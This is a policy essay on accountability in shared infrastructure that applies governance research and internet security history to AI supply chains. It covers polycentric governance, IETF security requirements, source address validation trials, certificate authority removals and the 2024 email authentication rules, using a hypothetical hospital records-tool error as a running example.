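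People accept a regulator for different reasons. Some find it useful, some think what it does is right, and others can't imagine doing without it. Each group may want the regulator to account for different things, and a change that satisfies one group can lead another to withdraw its support. Black treats this as a dilemma that better procedures cannot fully remove. Regulators also respond to it strategically. They may do what a group asks, try to change what it wants, or choose which groups to listen to.

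The volunteers who maintain the hospital's records tool could face this dilemma after it displays the wrong patient's file. Hospitals might want them to say nothing publicly until every installation is corrected, while security researchers might want immediate disclosure. A company that pays two of the volunteers might want them to work on new features instead. The company has the most influence over them because it can stop paying, and the patient whose file was displayed has the least.

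Reporting to more audiences therefore doesn't necessarily make a body more accountable to the people it might harm, and may only increase the number of reports it has to write.

### When overlapping authority blurs responsibility

Lieberman (2011), in *The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa*, studied the response to HIV and AIDS in the Eastern Cape, where national, provincial and municipal governments worked on the same problems in the same places as foreign donors and charities. Lieberman used a survey of local councillors, interviews in four municipalities and a question in a national survey of adults, and found "accountability gaps" and several obstacles to delivering services.

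Provinces had the lead role in health, but most South Africans thought that dealing with HIV was primarily the national government's job. Donors and charities did much of the work, yet fewer than 20% of Eastern Cape residents named them as appropriate authorities. Lieberman argues in *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?* that this mismatch between perceived and actual responsibility makes it harder for citizens to hold the right people to account. A voter who blames the national government for a badly run provincial clinic puts no pressure on the province.

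Some areas had both municipal clinics and better-funded provincial ones, which duplicated some services and fought over funding. Municipalities that relied on money from higher levels of government struggled to hire permanent staff. Charities complained about the time they spent on paperwork for donors, including PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme. This fits Black's account well, since the charities were answering in detail to funders who could withdraw their money.

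Lieberman is scathing about advice that tells such organisations to coordinate. Coordination is the result of a good system, and rival organisations will not coordinate without strong incentives and enforceable sanctions. The same objection applies to AI safety policies that call on "all stakeholders" to cooperate but give no one the job of making them do so.

A defender of polycentric governance can reply that the Eastern Cape lacked what the theory requires. Vincent Ostrom never claimed that every polycentric system was efficient, and he held that such a system performs well only if it can resolve conflicts. Lieberman criticizes overlapping bodies that had no clear hierarchy and no way to enforce commitments. On this view, the Eastern Cape is a case of fragmentation and confirms the theory.

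The reply is fair, but it becomes circular if defenders use it for every failure. If they call every successful system polycentric and every failed one fragmented, no result could count against the theory. To avoid this, researchers have to check for the conditions before they know how well the system performed. The eight design principles allow this, because an observer can find out whether a fishery has a dispute procedure without knowing whether its fish stocks survived.

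Another reply is that a single authority can fail too, and may then be harder to correct. In 2002, after activists sued, South Africa's Constitutional Court, which the national government did not control, ordered the government to lift its restrictions on nevirapine, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mother to child. Lieberman's research cannot show which danger is greater, because it covers four municipalities in one province and has no centralised system to compare them with. Lieberman says it does not identify the best structure, even for South Africa.

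### How polycentric systems decay

A system can also start with the right conditions and lose them. In *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020), McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel, sympathetic critics working in the Ostroms' tradition, look for causes of decline inside the system. The dangers they consider include inequality between the centres, excessive complexity and failures of coordination.

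These dangers can reinforce one another. A wealthy organisation can afford to attend every meeting and employ people who understand every rule, so it has more influence on the next set of rules. As the rules multiply, smaller organisations find it harder to follow them and eventually stop taking part. The centres remain formally independent, but one makes most of the decisions. Vincent Ostrom required that no single group dominate all the centres.

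AI supply chains are already unequal, as the map by Cen and colleagues showed. A gatekeeper such as a dominant cloud firm could enforce safety rules, but it could also write them to suit itself. Under the theory, the firm's power is beneficial only if another body can check how the firm uses it.

Neglect can happen even when the structure is right on paper. New York City and Flint, Michigan, both supply drinking water within the American federal system, where city, state and national authorities share the work. New York's arrangements have been an international model for decades. Flint's officials made a series of errors in the mid-2010s that turned the city into a symbol of neglect.

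Nobody knows how common such decline is. Baldwin and colleagues systematically reviewed the evidence and concluded that polycentric governance has both good and bad results. They also found that researchers have mostly not studied how these systems change over time, which makes it hard to explain why they work in some places and not in others. They propose tracking each system's context, operation and results, and the feedback from those results. In principle, feedback can repair a system as well as weaken it. For instance, a serious data leak might persuade the organisations that share a tool to start paying for its maintenance.

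### Does the theory fit shared AI components?

Any number of hospitals can run the same published model without using it up. The model is therefore closer to a public good than to a fishery, where each fish can be caught only once, and the danger is free riding. Users can, however, exhaust the time of the people who maintain a component. Every badly written complaint takes time that volunteers could have spent on the code.

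Membership is a greater obstacle. People in a fishing village know who fishes there and can see a strange boat in the harbour, but a stranger can download a published model or tool, change it and run it on a private server without its makers ever finding out. The makers then have no list of users and cannot monitor or warn them. Expelling such a user has little effect because they keep their copy, though they may lose access to future corrections.

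Ostrom's own findings are a reason for caution here. With the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, she ran laboratory experiments in which eight people each decided how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. The group would have earned far more by investing a total of 36 tokens than by investing the 64 that standard theory predicted. When the players could not communicate, they invested even more than 64. Allowing them to talk reduced the overuse and raised their joint earnings, even though no one could enforce their agreements. From these experiments and their fieldwork, the three concluded that pessimistic predictions hold up well where people do not know one another and cannot communicate. People who download a popular model are generally in that position.

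Hosted components fit Ostrom's principles better. A company that runs a model on its own servers has accounts for its customers, can log their requests, and can warn or suspend them. It meets the requirements for boundaries and sanctions, and part of the requirement for monitoring. However, the monitor is the supplier, whereas Ostrom's monitors were users or answered to them. The monitoring requirement would be fully met only if customers had some power over how the company monitors them and could inspect the company in turn. The logs may also contain patients' records, so even a willing hospital could not simply open them to the other customers.

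AI also differs from fishing in who may bear the harm, and better records would not change that. Fishers who empty a lake lose their own living, so an arrangement that serves its members also protects the fish. The people who run an AI component may pass the harm to outsiders. A group of hospitals and software firms could have clear membership, fair penalties and quick dispute procedures, and last for decades while its mistakes harmed patients. Under the principle that most of the people affected should help make the rules, patients would therefore have a say, along with the organisations that use the software.

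The theory is most useful for groups whose members know one another and expect to keep working together. Internet network operators are one example. Another might be twenty hospitals that all use the volunteers' records tool. They could register their installations, pay for the tool's maintenance in proportion to their use, and appoint someone to check that every member has installed the latest correction. A hospital that fell behind would get a reminder first and lose its vote only if it ignored several. Each hospital would then answer to nineteen others that run the same code and can judge its excuses. The agreement would not bind a clinic that downloaded the tool without joining.

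## Whom did internet standards make responsible for security?

The internet's engineers had to plan for networks that joined without signing any agreement. No organisation ran the whole internet, and none could make every operator follow its rules. Many of the rules came from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes and maintains internet protocols. The IETF is a steward, since other organisations build the software and run the networks. It publishes protocol definitions and advice in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs).

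### The end-to-end argument

Designers need to know where in the network a job can be done before they decide who should do it. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argue in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that some functions can be fully implemented only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. A partial version inside the network may still improve performance.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The disk may return the wrong data, software may garble the file, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. The program should therefore store a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads the new copy back from its disk, computes the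 checksum again and sends it to the first computer. If the numbers differ, the program starts over. This check catches errors wherever they occur, so a better network reduces retries but doesn't make the final copy more accurate.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gateways linked the local networks. They checked data as it travelled from one gateway to the next, but not while it sat inside one. Programmers knew about the checks and assumed that the network was reliable. Then one gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

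Making the network more reliable is still worth some effort, though it doesn't have to be perfect. If the network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets has a 37% chance of arriving whole, and a file of 1,000 packets has a chance of about one in 23,000. A program that had to resend the whole file after any loss would hardly ever finish sending the larger one.

Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypts the data, users have to trust it with the keys, and the data is exposed between reaching the destination computer and reaching the right application. The application must also check who sent the message. Network encryption serves a different purpose, which is to stop a user or program inside an organisation from deliberately leaking the organisation's secrets.

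The end-to-end argument shows where a function can work, but not who should be responsible for it. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors concludes that the right place for security depends on who is responsible for providing it. Armies, for example, encrypt the links between their computers because they buy ordinary commercial machines that they don't trust to keep secrets. Moors also thinks the network, rather than the endpoints, should control congestion, because it is naive to expect commercial users to slow down their own traffic for everyone else's benefit.

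At the hospital, an end-to-end check would compare the name and date of birth on a file with those of the patient the doctor had selected, just before the assistant displayed the file. This would catch a wrong file whether the model or the records tool had caused the error. But it would not show which of them was at fault, so the hospital would still need records from inside the system. Moors notes this weakness of end-to-end checks in general.

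### Six guidelines for a network that nobody ran

*Guidelines for the Secure Operation of the Internet* (RFC 1281; Pethia, Crocker and Fraser, 1991) set out six guidelines that divided security work among everyone who used, ran or built the network.

| Guideline | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Users | Learn and respect the security policies of the systems they use, and answer for their own behaviour |
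| 2 | Users | Protect their own data with the tools available, and help to protect the system |
| 3 | Computer and network service providers | Keep their own systems secure, and tell users about security policies and changes to them |
| 4 | Vendors and developers | Supply sound systems with adequate security controls |
| 5 | Users, providers and vendors | Cooperate, for example by warning another site about a break-in |
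| 6 | Developers of new protocols, hardware and software | Consider security during design |

The sixth guideline also calls for continual improvement of security protocols, without naming anyone to do it.

The reasoning behind the third guideline is the most relevant to AI infrastructure. Because nobody managed the internet centrally, Pethia and colleagues concluded that the owners and operators of its parts were responsible for security. They added that even under a central authority, the people who run a computer would still have to secure it. Operators also had duties to other sites. A site could choose to leave its systems open, but attackers might then use it to reach other sites and hide their identity. Each site was responsible for its users' behaviour and should be ready to help other sites.

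Under the fourth guideline, developers were supposed to evaluate a system's security before releasing it, describe its security features and fix any flaws, even if they gave the system away. Sites then had to install the fixes. Under these guidelines, the volunteers who maintain the hospital's records tool would have to correct the way it matches names, and the hospital would have to install the correction. RFC 1281 does not say who would pay the volunteers.

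The guidelines are more specific about incidents. Each site should name a security contact, list that person in public directories and authorise them in advance to act. This would address part of the accountability horizon, because a stranger who noticed a problem would at least know whom to call. But the site did not have to tell anyone about a break-in, and Pethia and colleagues accepted that it might prefer to keep quiet to protect its reputation.

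All of this was voluntary. The document compares the internet's rules to etiquette and calls them "largely, unenforceable" unless they coincide with national law. It also suggests that, because joining the internet is optional, those who join accept its rules and can be sanctioned for breaking them. However, it doesn't assign anyone to sanction a careless network or vendor. The six guidelines call only users "accountable", while providers and vendors are merely "responsible".

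Fraser and Crocker (2008), in *Epilogue for RFC 1281, Guidelines for the Secure Operation of the Internet*, described the guidelines as a bold attempt to guide a "growing, diverse, largely cooperating ecosystem". The guidelines depended heavily on that cooperation. Other operators would probably complain about an operator who ignored them, but a fine or disconnection would have to come from somewhere else.

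### What protocol designers had to do

The IETF had more power over the people who wrote its protocols, because it could refuse to publish their work as a standard. *Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) traces the first "Security Considerations" section in an RFC to 1990. It was a single sentence stating that the memo did not discuss security issues. Such sections became compulsory in October 1993, through a one-sentence instruction that gave no advice on what to write. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026), the engineer Brian Carpenter recalls that most of the early sections were "very weak for many years".

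A dispute over encryption led to a stronger rule. Some governments restricted the export of strong encryption, and in April 1995 participants at an IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, discussed whether IETF standards should support weaker, exportable encryption. They overwhelmingly agreed that standards should use the best security available, regardless of national policies. Engineers called this the Danvers Doctrine, and over time they extended it to mean every IETF protocol should operate securely.

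*Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002), published as RFC 3365, made the doctrine official IETF practice. It distinguishes between "must implement" and "must use". Developers must build the security feature into their software, but whoever deploys the software may leave it off. Schiller thought this reasonable because some networks are isolated and security processing can slow them down. Developers still have to include the feature so that operators can turn it on if they need it later.

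The right feature depends on the application. Schiller gives the example of a system that opens and closes a building's heating vents. It probably doesn't matter if an outsider can read the commands, but the system has to verify who sent them, or a stranger could change the temperature.

Designers often objected that their protocol was only for protected environments, such as a company's private network. Schiller rejected this excuse because nobody can predict where people will use a protocol. Protocols designed for private networks had ended up on the public internet, and by the time anyone noticed, it was too late to add security. Rescorla and Korver (2003) add, in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, that a network that looks isolated may have an outside connection its owners have overlooked, and that some of the most serious threats come from insiders. The same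 excuse would be weak for an AI tool written for use on one laptop if other people could download it and connect it to a hospital's files.

Rescorla and Korver's guidelines, RFC 3552, set out what a Security Considerations section should contain. Protocol authors must describe which attacks the protocol prevents, which it does not prevent, and which they have ignored and why. They must cover at least eavesdropping, several kinds of message tampering and attempts to overload the system. They must assume that the protocol will run across many organisations with no firewalls, and they cannot simply state that another protocol will provide the security. They should also describe the risks that remain for users and operators once the protections are in place.

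The IETF enforced this to some extent. Rescorla and Korver note that the steering group that approves IETF standards will generally reject a protocol without strong authentication, a reliable way to verify who is communicating. However, anyone can still use a protocol that the IETF has rejected.

The guidelines concentrate on attackers who control the connection, and generally assume that the computers at each end are sound. The hospital's problem involved no attack, so a section that covered every attack on Rescorla and Korver's list might still not mention a records tool that returns the nearest match.

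### Surveillance and the people affected

In 2014 the IETF added mass surveillance to the threats that protocol designers had to consider. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded this consensus as RFC 7258. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that subverts the intentions of the people communicating without their agreement. The motive makes no difference, because a protocol cannot block criminals while letting through a government or company that uses the same techniques.

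Designers needed a good answer if someone asked whether surveillance was relevant to their protocol and how they had dealt with it, but they did not have to write a new section about it. This is a form of accountability, though the document specifies no penalty for a bad answer. The document also accepts that some monitoring is useful, for example to manage a network or filter spam, and leaves engineers to balance these uses against protection from surveillance as cases arise.

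Six years later the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that considers the internet's overall design, said in *The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, 2020, RFC 8890) that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of others. End users are people, but they don't have to operate the technology themselves. For a protocol that manages routers, they are the people on the network, not the routers' administrator. Someone who appears in a photograph may also have interests in how a system processes it.

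Nottingham's use of "end user" differs from Schiller's, which included any organisation that deploys a technology. At the hospital, Schiller's end user could be the hospital, which may turn a control off. Nottingham's would include the patient whose file the assistant displayed. A rule that lets the hospital decide whether to turn off the control may do little for the patient.

Nottingham acknowledges that such people are hard to consult. Few are technical experts, the work can take years, and they seldom take part until a change affects them in a way they dislike. Campaign groups often understand these people's needs well but cannot attend everything and may not be representative. Nottingham suggests that engineers go to the affected groups' own events instead of waiting for them to join the IETF's mailing lists. Even so, each working group decides what counts as harm to users, so patients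 would still depend on engineers to act on what they heard.

Protocol design can also give users some power without consulting them. A web browser stands between a person and a website and limits what the site can do on the person's computer. Because several browsers follow the same standards, people can switch if theirs serves them badly. Nottingham contrasts this with internet-connected household devices, many of which work only with the manufacturer's software.

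### Did the requirements work?

The rules on discussing security in RFCs did change what designers wrote. Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues analysed 8,437 RFCs published over 49 years, using software to identify paragraphs that would alert a reader to a security problem. After the one-sentence rule of 1993, RFC authors wrote more about security and covered more topics, inside and outside the compulsory section. The detailed guidelines of 2003 improved this further. But in roughly half of the documents, the first draft contained little about security and later drafts added little more.

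The study compares documents from before and after each rule, so it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of growing concern about attacks. One of its measures counts keywords for ten topics from the 2003 guidelines, so authors could raise a document's score by mentioning those topics without making the protocol safer.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020) counted words in sections published from 2003 to 2019 to see whether authors responded to major security incidents, and found no significant change in wording. Counting words is a crude test, since an author can describe a new attack in old vocabulary. In *investigating potential security vulnerability manifestation through various analyses inferences regarding internet rfcs*, the security company NCC Group examined almost 8,900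 RFCs and judged their security requirements inconsistent. In 2016 Nir and Westerlund drafted a replacement for the 2003 guidelines, but the draft expired.

A requirement can also fail when developers turn the document into software. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) examined a system that helps networks verify who may announce a block of internet addresses, and traced errors in its software to vague or inconsistent passages in the RFCs. The paper's reviewers warned that some differences between programs might be deliberate choices by developers, with no effect on security. *It Takes a Village* (2025) points out that engineers often update a protocol's sample software more frequently than its text, so other developers treat the software as the real standard. This gives the people who maintain the sample more influence over security than their formal role suggests.

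A clearly written standard may still leave developers a choice about security. IETF documents use "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for options. *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (2023) found that some security measures for QUIC, a protocol for carrying internet traffic, are only recommended or optional, so a program can omit them and still comply with the standard.

The IETF could insist that designers include a security control in a protocol, but it had no comparable power over developers or operators. Farrell and Tschofenig state that it does not control how anyone implements or deploys its specifications. Operators therefore made the final decision about whether to use a control, and they often had little incentive to choose well. Schiller describes how attackers in 2000 took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to overwhelm other sites.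 An operator who leaves a control off can therefore be free riding, because the harm may fall on others.

Default settings are a way to influence operators without giving them orders. In 1991 Pethia and colleagues asked for security defaults that suited the growing number of users without technical training. Schiller's rule doesn't settle whether security features should be on by default, because it covers both operators who disable a feature and operators who enable one. If an operator never looks at the settings, the default determines whether the control runs. If the volunteers' records tool opened no files until the hospital listed the wards it needed, a hospital that skipped this step would notice immediately, because its assistant would not work. If the tool opened every file by default, the hospital might not notice its omission until a doctor saw the wrong patient's notes.

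## Which internet security controls did independent operators adopt, and why?

Since 2000, the IETF has advised network operators to block outgoing packets with forged sender addresses. Nobody can make them, and many don't. The companies that issue security certificates to websites are just as independent of one another, but they follow much stricter rules because browser makers can put them out of business. This difference helps explain why operators adopt some security controls and neglect others.

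### Forged sender addresses

A computer that sends a packet of data over the internet fills in both the destination address and the sender address. Routers need only the destination to deliver the packet, so a packet with a false sender address usually arrives.

Attackers flood a victim with traffic by sending small requests to many public servers with the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim, who sees only the servers and can't easily find out who sent the requests. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) describes a different attack from April 2019, in which an attacker made suspicious scans that seemed to come from large American banks. Security products blacklisted the banks' addresses, and people who used those products could no longer reach their banks.

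The remedy is source address validation. A provider knows which addresses it has assigned to its customers, so its routers can drop outgoing packets with any other source address. The operator either maintains a list of permitted addresses or has each router check packets against its own table of routes. Both methods take skilled work, and a mistake can make routers drop customers' legitimate packets.

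The filter stops only attacks that start inside the operator's own network, not forged packets from other networks. The operator therefore pays for protection that benefits everyone else, which is a free-rider problem. Filtering doesn't improve the operator's reputation either. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) points out that customers and other providers usually can't see whether a network filters.

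Luckie and colleagues measured filtering by having volunteers install a program that sends forged packets to the researchers' servers. If the packets arrive, the volunteer's network isn't filtering them. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the tested networks let forged packets out. Filtering had not measurably increased in a decade.

Poor incentives are only part of the explanation. An operator can also block packets that arrive from outside with a source address from inside its own network. Blocking them protects the operator itself, yet Luckie and colleagues found that at least two-thirds of the tested networks did not block them.

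### Notices that changed nothing

Between 2016 and 2018 the same team sent 1,877 private emails to operators whose networks had failed the test. The emails went out in bursts, but no bursts of repairs followed, and repairs did not slow when the emails stopped. The team concluded that the emails had no measurable effect on outgoing filtering.

In April 2018 it also began to name unfiltered networks every month on operators' public mailing lists. Repairs then rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. Public embarrassment may have caused the rise, but there was no comparison group to rule out other causes.

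*Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with network operators. The researchers scanned the internet for misconfigured devices that forward packets without correcting the sender address, which reveal whether the surrounding network filters out packets with false sender addresses. They found 2,320 operators in 118 countries whose networks did not filter out these packets.

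The researchers assigned the operators to one of eight treatments or to a control group that received no message. They emailed some operators directly. For others, they asked the national computer emergency team to pass on the warning, and in Brazil a trusted national body sent the warning itself. A further group had their networks named on a public mailing list. Some messages added that 75% of operators already filtered, and others asked recipients to filter in return for the protection they received from other networks' filtering. The first notices went out in October 2020, and reminders followed in December.

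| What the operator received | Operators | Stopped sending forged packets by February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 345 | 32.5% |
| A plain notice | 637 | 32.3% |
| A notice with an appeal to return the favour | 539 | 32.5% |
| A notice saying that most operators filter | 472 | 31.8% |

The remaining 327 operators were in the mailing-list group. They did slightly better than the control group, but only the Brazilian result was statistically significant, and barely so. The trial compared 12 groups of operators with a control group, so there was roughly an even chance of at least one such result even if no notice had worked. Another group did significantly worse than its control group. Public naming may have helped modestly, but the trial offers no good evidence that it did.

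About a third of the control group seemed to improve without prompting. Some of these operators had probably upgraded their equipment or changed their policies, and in other cases the misconfigured device may have disappeared. Without a control group, the study's emails could easily have appeared to cause these improvements.

Only 32 operators answered a follow-up survey, so its figures are a rough guide. Ninety percent knew that their networks lacked filtering, some because of earlier notices, which suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle. When asked why they did not filter, 30% said they lacked the technical knowledge, another 30% said they lacked the time, and a further 18% feared downtime or poor performance.

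### A voluntary pledge

Operators can also promise to filter. In 2014 the Internet Society, a non-profit, began to build support for Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a set of good practices that operators publicly commit to follow. By August 2019, 159 of the 205 MANRS member organisations said they were committed to source address validation.

MANRS asked applicants to submit a test of their own network, and in tests of this kind only 11% of members' networks let forged packets out. Luckie and colleagues then looked at tests that visitors to members' networks had probably run, which 25.0% of members' networks failed, compared with 22.0% of networks in general. Members were no more likely than other operators to filter forged packets throughout their networks.

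In *OSAVRoute*, a newer and more favourable study, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found at least some filtering in 45.2% of members' networks and 18.8% of other networks. They credit the initiative's recent work, but the comparison can't show whether membership leads operators to filter or careful operators are more likely to join.

The pledge had more than 1,300 participants by 2026, according to MANRS (2026), but they run only about 1.6% of the networks on the internet. Filtering is also only recommended, so participants can skip it and keep their membership.

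### The latest measurements

Wang and colleagues tested 3,310 networks in March and April 2025 and found that 84.2% did no outgoing filtering, compared with about 20% in the volunteer project's data for the preceding year. They attribute much of the gap to the volunteers, who tend to know about the problem already. MANRS members made up 23.9% of the networks that volunteers tested, but 4.3% of those in the new study.

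The new method may instead overestimate the share of unfiltered networks. It works only on networks that contain a certain misconfigured device, and operators who leave such devices running may be less careful than average. The true share is therefore probably between the two figures.

*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a further round of tests in January 2026 found no outgoing filtering in 85.8% of 2,648 networks and consistent filtering in 11.0%. Those figures are for the older and more common type of internet address. For the newer type, 80.5% of networks filtered consistently, but that result comes only from tests run by volunteers.

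The rise from a quarter to more than four-fifths doesn't mean that operators have stopped filtering since 2019, because the methods differ. But there is little sign of progress. *Martians Among Us* (2025) examined 84 sets of measurements and found a clear increase in the share of networks carrying packets with sender addresses that should never appear on the public internet.

Operators may also be wrong about their own networks. One nationwide provider told Wang and colleagues that it filtered everywhere between its city networks and its backbone, but about 10% of the addresses the researchers tested could send forged packets out. In most of the affected address blocks, the engineers had wrongly assumed that their routers blocked traffic by default. The provider corrected these errors once it saw the results.

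CAIDA, the research group that runs the volunteer project, still publicly names networks that fail tests, and some operators have ignored this for years. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Jul 2025* (2025) lists North American networks that had failed tests since 2016 and shows no improvements that month. One of them, ACS-INTERNET, first failed in September 2016 and appears among the repairs in CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), nine and a half years later.

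### Could anyone enforce filtering?

Most networks reach the rest of the internet through a larger one, called a transit provider, which could act as a gatekeeper by filtering their traffic or refusing to carry it. Luckie and colleagues calculated that about 38% of all networks had only one transit provider in 2019, so that provider could have filtered their traffic with little risk of discarding legitimate packets. But transit providers hesitate to filter, partly because a customer might later sign up with a second provider and start sending valid packets that the filter would block. Cutting off a careless network would also protect others but lose the provider a paying customer.

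Governments could make filtering a condition of their contracts. Luckie and colleagues heard that American officials had planned to require it of companies selling cloud services to federal agencies, but dropped the idea when the companies called it "too hard to implement." This is an anecdote, but cloud companies have a clear interest in avoiding such a requirement, because many of them sell protection against the attacks that filtering would prevent.

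The researchers concluded that the remaining networks would probably filter only if equipment makers turned filtering on by default. Operators would then not each need to find the time and expertise to set it up.

### Why one bad certificate authority endangers every website

A browser connecting to a bank's website must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website therefore presents a certificate, a signed file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, explains that Chrome then checks whether a recognised certificate authority issued the certificate. Certificate authorities are organisations that confirm an applicant controls a domain and then sign its certificate. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities called a root store. If a site's certificate comes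 from an authority that isn't on the list, visitors see a warning instead of the page.

With few exceptions, any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website. A bank that uses the most careful authority is still at risk, because an attacker needs a false certificate from only one of the others. The attacker must also intercept traffic between the visitor and the website, for example by controlling the visitor's internet provider.

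In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites, even though Google was not a DigiNotar customer. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that the Google certificate had been used against about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, where it let the attackers read people's Gmail.

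DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the browser makers. They found out at the end of August, after a man in Iran reported a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the correct keys for Google's own sites. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

### Making every certificate public

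The browser makers had always had the power to remove DigiNotar, but for weeks they had no idea that they needed to. Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency to solve this problem by putting certificates on public record. It works as follows:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends a near-final copy to several public logs, which various organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, promising to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day.
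3. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate and gives it to the website.
4. The browser checks that the certificate has receipts from enough logs. Chrome has required this of all new certificates since 2018.
5. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that the owners never requested.

The logs are hard to falsify. Software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final fingerprint, and anyone who had kept a copy of it would notice. Checking the log also takes little computation. About 30 fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular certificate is in a log of a billion, because doubling the size of the log adds only one more.

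Certificate Transparency makes a false certificate much harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent an authority from issuing one. In 2015 Google searched the logs and found a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. Employees of Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had created it as a test.

### How browser makers remove an authority

Google found further failures at Symantec in 2017 and announced that Chrome would stop trusting its certificates in stages, ending in October 2018. An immediate ban would have disrupted much of the web because so many websites depended on Symantec. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. In 2024 Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced that they would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority, after a series of compliance failures. Entrust also sold its certificate business.

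Chrome requires that a certificate authority's value to users exceed the risk of trusting it. Google applied this test to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). It cited a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress, but did not accuse either company of issuing certificates to criminals.

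The dated receipts helped limit the disruption. Chrome continued to accept certificates whose earliest receipt was dated 31 July 2025 or earlier, and rejected later ones. The two companies therefore lost new business at once, but websites could keep their existing certificates until they expired and then switch to another authority.

Gradual removal is too slow if attackers may already be able to forge certificates. On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had generated eight of its signing keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work out the secret half of each key. According to EconoTimes' *Chrome and Firefox Block eMudhra Certificates After Key Flaw* (2026), six of the eight were for website certificates, and Mozilla warned that an attacker could use a weak key to issue a certificate for an unrelated website.

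The browser makers blocked the keys within days. Google then removed one of the two eMudhra entries on Chrome's list and asked the company how it managed its other keys. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that the answers did not satisfy Google, so Chrome would also stop trusting new certificates under the second entry. By then eMudhra had announced that it was leaving the business. It first estimated that about 30,000 certificates would have to be replaced, as EconoTimes reported in *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

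The threat of removal has not made every authority careful. Unmitigated Risk's blog post *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* describes the 2025 removals as part of a long pattern in which some authorities fail to learn from others' mistakes. But removal protects the public even if it deters no one, because a careless authority can do little damage once browsers ignore its certificates.

### The bulk email rules of 2024

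Email senders can also forge their address by putting someone else's domain in the "From" line. Three standards let a domain's owner counter this by publishing a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF), signing each message (DKIM), and telling recipients what to do with messages that fail these checks (DMARC). All three were available for years, but many senders did not use them.

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use three email authentication standards: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google defined bulk senders as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders also had to make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Messages that broke the rules could go to spam or be rejected.

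Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. This is a before-and-after comparison by the company that made the rules, and the trial of filtering notices shows how misleading such comparisons can be. But the drop was large, and senders had an obvious reason to comply.

The rules required fairly little. A sender could satisfy the DMARC requirement even while asking recipients to take no action against forgeries. Criminals can also register their own domains and authenticate their messages correctly.

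### What made the difference?

| | Source address validation | Website certificates | Bulk email authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Network operators | Certificate authorities | Senders |
| Who benefits | Mostly other networks | Everyone who uses the web | Recipients, and senders whose names criminals would forge |
| Who can see a violation | Hardly anyone without a special test | Anyone who searches the logs, for certificates but not for how an authority protects its keys | The mailbox provider, for every message |
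| Who can refuse service | Transit providers, which seldom do | Browser makers | Mailbox providers |

Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of each difference, but they rule out some simple explanations. Many operators would benefit from blocking packets that falsely claim to come from inside their own networks but do not block them, so self-interest alone does not explain adoption. Public exposure is not enough either, since the public list for July 2025 still included networks that first failed a test in 2016. The DigiNotar case shows that the power to refuse service achieves little if violations stay hidden. The certificate and email rules worked because the party that could see a violation could also act on it.

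Browser makers and mailbox providers also have a reason to act, because the victims are their own users. The forged packets that a transit provider's customers send, however, usually harm people who are not its customers.

The number of operators may also matter. There are tens of thousands of independently run networks but far fewer certificate authorities, so browser makers can investigate each authority. Bulk email senders are also numerous, but mailbox providers can police them because software can check every message automatically.

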